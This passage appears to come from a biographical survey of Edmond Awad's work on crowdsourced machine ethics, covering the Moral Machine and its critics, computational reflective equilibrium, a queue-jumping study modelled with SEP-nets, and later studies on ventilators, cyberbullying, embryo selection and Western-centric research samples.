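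One of their examples shows why expertise may not be enough. Suppose ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program for driverless cars would cut the deaths to 15 passengers and five cyclists, and another to one passenger and 19 cyclists. Both save 80 lives, so a safety engineer has no technical reason to prefer either. The public's reaction might also depend on the country. The authors expected that a rule favouring law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers would win wide acceptance in the Netherlands and Singapore but might cause anger in the United States, Sweden and Britain.

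They also answered the objection that people's choices on a website may not match what they would do when driving. They argued that manufacturers can program a car to do what people think best on reflection, rather than copy a frightened driver's reflexes. If that is right, the answers people give under time pressure are a poor guide to what a car should do. Critics also feared that the dilemmas would frighten people away from driverless cars, but the authors replied that their team had tested this and found no evidence of it.

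Awad made the case to a wider audience in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, a Behavioral Scientist essay that calls the role of crowdsourced opinion "modest yet valuable". The essay compares the Moral Machine with the opinion polls and public consultations that policymakers already use. Polls are expensive and often don't show why people answered as they did, while consultations mostly reach those who already follow the issue. A website can attract far more people and vary the questions at random, but a government that wants to know its own citizens' views still has to survey a representative sample.

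### When the majority is wrong

Moral Machine visitors preferred to spare people of higher social status, but few ethicists would conclude that a doctor's life is worth more than a homeless person's. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) raised this objection in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. They noted that in the Southern cluster the preference for high status was almost as strong as the preference for the young. The website did not test preferences about ethnicity, but smaller studies have found that some people discriminate by race in such dilemmas. Policymakers should ignore such a preference however strong it is. Most people once held views about women that almost everyone now rejects. The philosopher John Harris went further and called the Moral Machine "useless".

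Awad accepts part of this. In *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, he gave the preference for people of high status as an example of public opinion that policymakers should ignore. He added that they might also ignore the priority many people give to children, but would have to present that decision in a way the public could accept. He would let the public decide only when both options are defensible.

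This answers the charge that he confuses what is popular with what is right, but someone must still make the hardest judgment, which is deciding which options are defensible before the public's answers can count. Those answers cannot settle that. Age is a harder case than status. The German commission rejected all discrimination by age, so it left no defensible options for public opinion to choose between on that question. Yet the 2018 *Nature* paper offered the preference for sparing the young as one of three "building blocks" for discussing universal machine ethics, because it was among the strongest preferences. Savulescu and his co-authors object that the strength of a preference is the wrong test.

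Using public opinion as a tie-breaker can also turn prejudice into policy. Suppose experts are divided between two defensible ways of allocating ventilators, and the public prefers one because it disadvantages an unpopular group. To avoid acting on that prejudice, experts would need to know why people answered as they did.

Ignoring the public is also risky because, as Savulescu and colleagues point out, ethical theories contradict each other and rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, who are also swayed by how a question is worded. They propose including public attitudes in a deliberation that looks for coherence between attitudes, behaviour and ethical principles. Attitudes would count for more where reasonable people disagree, and would stop counting if they turned out to come from bias. Awad's tie-breaker has no such test. Their proposal is a form of reflective equilibrium,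 a method in ethics that adjusts principles and judgments about cases until they cohere. Awad soon published his own version.

### Computational ethics

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, proposed a research programme modelled on the study of vision. The neuroscientist David Marr had explained seeing as an algorithm that turns one kind of information into another, and this helped both the engineers who built machine vision and the scientists who studied human sight. Awad and Levine, who contributed equally, hoped to do the same for ethics. Their 18 co-authors came from fields including philosophy, psychology, law and economics. The Andersons were among them, but Beishui Liao was not. (The Liao on the list is the philosopher S. Matthew Liao.)

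The programme aims to help engineers build ethical AI and to describe human moral judgment in computational terms. Levine's own research serves the second aim. When no rule covers a situation, people sometimes ask what would happen if everyone did the same thing. A 2020 study led by Levine developed a computational model of this reasoning. The model predicts how acceptable people will find an action, based on an estimate of how many people would want to do it and the consequences if they all did.

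The two goals meet in what the authors call computational reflective equilibrium. It works as a cycle.

1. Researchers write a moral principle in a form a computer can apply, such as logic or code.
2. They measure the intuitions of representative samples of experts and the public about particular cases.
3. They choose test cases and a measure of success, such as accuracy or bias, and compare what the principle recommends with what people judge.
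4. Where the two conflict, they revise or abandon one of them.
5. They repeat the comparison with new cases.

One of the paper's examples is kidney exchange, in which an algorithm matches donors with compatible patients. The obvious principle is to make as many matches as possible, but several sets of matches may reach the maximum while saving different people. Designers could break such ties using the weight the public gives to patients' characteristics. If the resulting algorithm favoured patients in better general health, which sounds reasonable, tests might show that it disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses. The designers would then revise the principle and test it again.

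The kidney research also suggests a better answer to the problem of status. Researchers can ask people which features ought to matter before asking them to choose between patients. If people say race is irrelevant but their choices depend on it, designers can correct the algorithm to match the considered view. Awad and his co-authors describe this as following what the public would believe without ignorance, confusion or bias. This approach would not help where people sincerely think status should count.

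Awad and colleagues admit that most of the researchers likely to dominate the field come from rich Western countries, so their solutions may not suit the rest of the world. They also acknowledge that an emphasis on algorithms may lead people to neglect moral ideas that are hard to formalise, and that the practical steps for reaching equilibrium remain to be determined. This last gap is the most serious, because when the public wants to spare the young and a commission forbids it, one side must give way and the cycle doesn't determine which side that should be.

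*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) offers some help. It applies to language models a version of reflective equilibrium that considers background theories, supported by largely independent evidence, as well as principles and judgments. For example, if psychologists find that an intuition depends on how a question is worded, that is a reason to revise the intuition and keep the principle. Awad and his co-authors mention scientific knowledge when they describe the traditional method, but their cycle compares only principles and intuitions.

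*A Framework for Ethical Judgment of Smart City Applications* (2025) cites computational ethics as part of the state of the art in the formal study of ethics, though a citation doesn't show that the cycle works. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) cautions that optimisation seeks the best solution to a goal somebody has already specified, whereas reflective equilibrium can revise the principles themselves. This caution applies to any computational version of reflective equilibrium. Awad and Levine's cycle preserves the distinction as long as people make the revisions, as Awad and Levine intended, but would not if engineers fixed the measure of success and left the rest to a program.

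Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) depart further from learning from human judgments in *Bounded Morality*, where they argue that directly imitating those judgments is the wrong approach. In their view, ethical AI depends on how much capacity a system has for moral reasoning and how it divides that capacity between considering more beings and thinking harder about how they affect each other. Awad and his co-authors agree that imitation fails in new situations, where a machine needs principles to reason from, but they would still check those principles against what people judge to be right.

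## Oxford and later work, 2022 to 2026

Awad spent part of this period on secondment at Oxford while remaining on the staff at Exeter. The secondment had begun by August 2023 and was due to last through May 2025, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute. The Faculty of Philosophy hosted him jointly with Ilina Singh's Neurosec centre in the Department of Psychiatry. In April 2025 the institute also listed him as a Turing Fellow at the Alan Turing Institute and an associate research scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. By April 2026 the Uehiro Oxford Institute had made him a research associate. Exeter still listed him as a senior lecturer in economics in June 2026.

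### When people accept queue-jumping

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked when people think it is acceptable to jump a queue, a more everyday situation than the Moral Machine's dilemmas, which critics had called far-fetched. Their co-authors included Rahwan and the IBM computer scientist Francesca Rossi. A journal version followed in 2024.

The rule against queue-jumping has many unwritten exceptions. A customer who drops a spoon can usually ask for another without queuing again, but a customer who wants a second soda has to wait. People recognise such exceptions more easily than machines do. A rule programmed by engineers may be too general for an unusual case, and a machine trained on examples may fail when an exception looks unlike any of them.

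Many psychologists think that moral judgment combines fast thinking, which applies rules, with slow thinking, which weighs outcomes. Awad and his co-authors proposed that people also use slow thinking to decide when to break a rule, and that they can do this in two ways. They may ask whether breaking the rule would do more good than harm, or what would happen if everyone felt free to break it. Levine had modelled the second kind of reasoning in 2020.

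The researchers recruited 407 people through Amazon's crowdworking site and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. They assigned each person at random to a deli (12 scenarios), a queue for a bathroom (seven) or airport security (six). For each scenario, participants answered yes or no to whether jumping the queue was acceptable. They also rated, from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off), how it would affect:

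- the first, middle and last person in the queue
- everyone in the queue combined
- the queue-jumper
- people in general, if everyone in that situation did the same

In a final question, participants estimated how likely the situation was to happen. Half the participants gave their verdicts before the ratings and half afterwards, but the order made no detectable difference in any scenario.

Acceptance varied by degrees, so participants were not all applying one simple rule. In each setting, they were most accepting of queue-jumping in an emergency: a diabetic who urgently needs sugar, someone about to vomit, and a traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes. All three want the main service, such as buying food at the deli, so they don't fit the plausible rule that people may jump the queue unless they want that service. The rule does fit the spoon and soda cases.

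Participants were less likely to accept queue-jumping when they expected worse consequences. Their answers to the question about everyone doing the same correlated most strongly with their verdicts. But the benefit to the queue-jumper had no significant effect in a later test, and the researchers concluded that participants were thinking only of the harm to others. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with participants' sympathy for emergencies. Their ratings of the benefit also did not depend on the reason for jumping the queue, although a diabetic surely needs sugar more than another customer needs a soda, so the question about benefit may have failed to measure need.

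### Turning the judgments into a formal model

Computer scientists often represent preferences with a CP-net, or conditional preference network. It can record, for example, that someone prefers red wine to white if the meal includes meat. An arrow from one variable to another means that the preference about the second depends on the first. A standard CP-net contains only variables that people have preferences about, so it has no place for a queue-jumper's reason or an estimate of the harm. Awad and colleagues added both and called the result a SEP-net. It has three kinds of variable:

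- **Scenario variables** describe the situation, such as the location and the reason for jumping the queue. They do not depend on anything else in the network.
- **Evaluation variables** hold estimates, such as how much worse off the last person in the queue would be. They can depend on the scenario and on each other.
- **Preference variables** hold what the person prefers, and can depend on any of the others. The queue study has only one, which is whether jumping the queue is acceptable.

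In the invented example below, a customer eating at the deli wants to skip the queue, either to get a refill of tap water or to buy another soda. The person judging the case accepts queue-jumping if both estimates are at least −10.

| | Tap water | Another soda |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario: location | Deli | Deli |
| Scenario: reason | Refill a glass | Buy a drink |
| Estimate: effect on the first person in the queue | −5 | −5 |
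| Estimate: effect if everyone in this situation did it | −5 | −30 |
| Verdict | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

Both requests take the cashier the same time, so they delay the first person in the queue equally. The verdicts differ because this judge thinks the queue would work much less well if everyone buying another drink could skip it. A computer finds a verdict by fixing the scenario, filling in the estimates and looking up the preferred answer. It doesn't need to compare outcomes from different scenarios, because nobody is choosing between a deli and an airport.

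An arrow can also run directly from the scenario to the verdict. For example, someone who never lets anybody jump an airport queue does not need to estimate anything. Awad and his co-authors treat this direct route as fast thinking and the route through the estimates as slow thinking.

They then used the survey to decide which arrows to draw. The reason for jumping the queue affected every estimate except that of the queue-jumper's benefit. Location affected only three of the seven estimates, but verdicts at the airport differed sharply from those at the deli and the bathroom, so the researchers drew an arrow directly from location to the verdict.

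That arrow is the least convincing part of the model. The researchers compared four reasons from each location, but most of the reasons differed between locations, so the reasons may explain the difference in verdicts better than the location does. A fairer test would use the same reason everywhere, such as a forgotten jacket. The researchers also acknowledge that they need more experiments to confirm that imagining everyone doing the same is a form of slow thinking.

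A SEP-net like the one above gives a single yes-or-no answer, so it can represent one person's judgment but not how opinion is split within a group. It also describes what people think is acceptable, which the researchers distinguish from what is actually acceptable. An engineer who wanted a robot to follow the model would still have to decide whose estimates to use and whether to trust them.

### Ventilators and a game about bullying

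During the COVID-19 pandemic, Awad, Bonnefon, Rahwan, Shariff and two colleagues surveyed the public about who should get a ventilator when there are too few. They published the results in 2022 as *Polarized Citizen Preferences for the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in 20 Countries*. This polarization is a problem for anyone who hopes that public preferences will settle questions that experts cannot.

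The survey also addressed a weakness of the original Moral Machine, whose users had all chosen to take part. Awad (2025) explains in *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants* that the team collected answers from volunteers in 20 countries through the Moral Machine website. It then paid survey companies for nationally representative samples in four countries, chosen to cover the three clusters from the 2018 study. A pattern that appears in both kinds of sample is less likely to be specific to people who enjoy online dilemmas.

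Awad and three co-authors also used a video game to study cyberbullying. *Virtual Harassment, Real Understanding* (Pérez, Castro and colleagues, 2023) reports on 224 pupils aged 12 to 16 in Greece, Belgium and Spain who played an adventure set in a high school, choosing what to say and do. The researchers thought a game would suit children better than a questionnaire, which children often see as a test. They still gave the pupils questionnaires about their backgrounds and self-esteem before the game, and another afterwards asking whether they had ever bullied anyone online.

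The team connected the answers with a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows show which variables each variable's probabilities depend on. Experts on cyberbullying drew the arrows, and the team estimated the probabilities from the pupils' answers. The most informative question was how to help Pol, a boy whom other characters mock. Players who answered that reporting the bullying is usually useless had an estimated 26.5% chance of having bullied someone online, compared with 7% for players who wanted to tell a teacher. Age, gender and other background facts revealed little when considered one at a time.

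The team then removed the answers about past bullying and let the network divide the players into two groups. The variables came out in almost the same order of importance as before, with a correlation of 0.92. Pérez and his co-authors took this to mean that the game might work without the questionnaire. But the comparison covers only the ranking of the variables, so it does not show that the network grouped the players correctly. The team also cautioned that the sample was small and that different arrows could change the results.

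### Working with a critic

Awad's collaborators at Oxford included Julian Savulescu, who had objected in 2021 to treating the strongest public preferences as building blocks for machine ethics. *Last Haven* (Awad, 2024) lists Savulescu and Singh as principal investigators of a study about conflicts between conservation and development. Savulescu's name appears beside collective reflective equilibrium, the method he had proposed for weighing public attitudes against ethical principles.

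The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Last Haven*, with Awad as lead researcher, uses an interactive format like the Moral Machine's. In one example, a lucrative farming project threatens the only remaining habitat for tigers. In another, a hospital would have to be demolished to make room for a sanctuary for endangered plants. Including both kinds of case is useful because some people may care more about leaving things as they are than about nature or human needs.

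On a second website, Tinker Tots, participants see several hypothetical embryos and decide which one to implant, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New Citizen Science project explores ethical dilemmas in embryo selection*. Each embryo has different chances of developing conditions such as heart disease or schizophrenia, or traits such as high IQ or musical talent.

In 2026, Awad, Colombatto and colleagues published a related study in *Nature Human Behaviour* on attitudes to testing embryos for low IQ, heart disease, antisocial behaviour and vision impairment. It used a separate sample recruited online. In NUS Medicine's *Embryo screening choices reveal a gap between attitudes and actions*, a member of the team said that people "do not think in categories when the choice is in front of them", and argued that policy should therefore consider how a condition or trait affects a child's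 life, whatever its label.

The researchers stress that the "actions" in that headline were hypothetical choices. They also warn that real genetic predictions are more limited than those in the study, especially for behaviour. Someone who picks an embryo on a screen risks nothing if the prediction is wrong, but a parent might pay for the test and rely on it.

The researchers think the wording of their questions may also account for much of the gap between their results and earlier ones (Uehiro Oxford Institute, 2026). They asked about avoiding low IQ and antisocial behaviour, while earlier studies had asked about selecting for high IQ and prosocial behaviour. If they are right, a government could find more or less support for the same technology depending on how it worded the question.

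### Machines as drivers and partners

Awad also continued to work on driverless cars, publishing *Morality on the road* in *Cognition* in 2025 with Liu, Chu and two other colleagues. Bonnefon explains in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI* that the article examines the gap between what people accept from a human driver in a dilemma and what they accept from a machine. The Moral Machine could not reveal such a gap because its questions covered only machines. Without this comparison, regulators might assume that the public wants driverless cars to follow the standards it applies to human drivers.

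Awad co-wrote *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025), a preprint about the norms that should govern how people and AI systems work together. Its 62 authors also include Savulescu and Singh. Awad is listed fourth, but most of the list is alphabetical, so the paper is better evidence of who he works with than of his own views.

### Whose judgments researchers collect

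Awad's own views are clearer in *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants*, which he wrote alone. Psychologists have known since at least 2010 that they study too many people from rich Western countries, who are unusual. To check whether the field had improved, Awad examined the studies that *Psychological Science* published in the first three months of 2023. Only 9% of their 69 samples came from non-Western countries, compared with 10% in both 2014 and 2017.

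He argues that lack of means is no longer an excuse, because researchers can now reach people in other ways:

- They can choose a few culturally distant countries.
- They can build a website that attracts volunteers.
- They can work with teams in many countries.
- They can advertise on social media.
- They can pay for survey panels.
- They can analyse existing records.

None of these is enough by itself. A few countries cannot represent the world, for example, and teams that collect data in different ways may mistake a difference in method for a difference in culture.

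Awad acknowledges drawbacks to his method. A site like the Moral Machine takes a lot of money and planning before anyone knows whether it will attract visitors, so the design has to produce useful results from a small sample as well as from millions of people. It also relies on short, pictorial questions and reaches mainly educated internet users. Educated people in non-Western countries tend to resemble Westerners, so even a site with answers from all over the world can understate how much cultures differ. The gaps between the Moral Machine's three clusters may therefore be wider among the general public than among its users.

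Awad sees the same problem in large language models. He cites research from 2023 which found that they perform common behavioural tasks more like Western people than like others. He thinks they could make knowledge more widely available but worries that they will spread the biases in their training data and make those biases harder to notice. Unlike a survey, which normally reports who answered it, a chatbot can give a typically Western opinion about a driverless-car dilemma without any sign of where that opinion came from.
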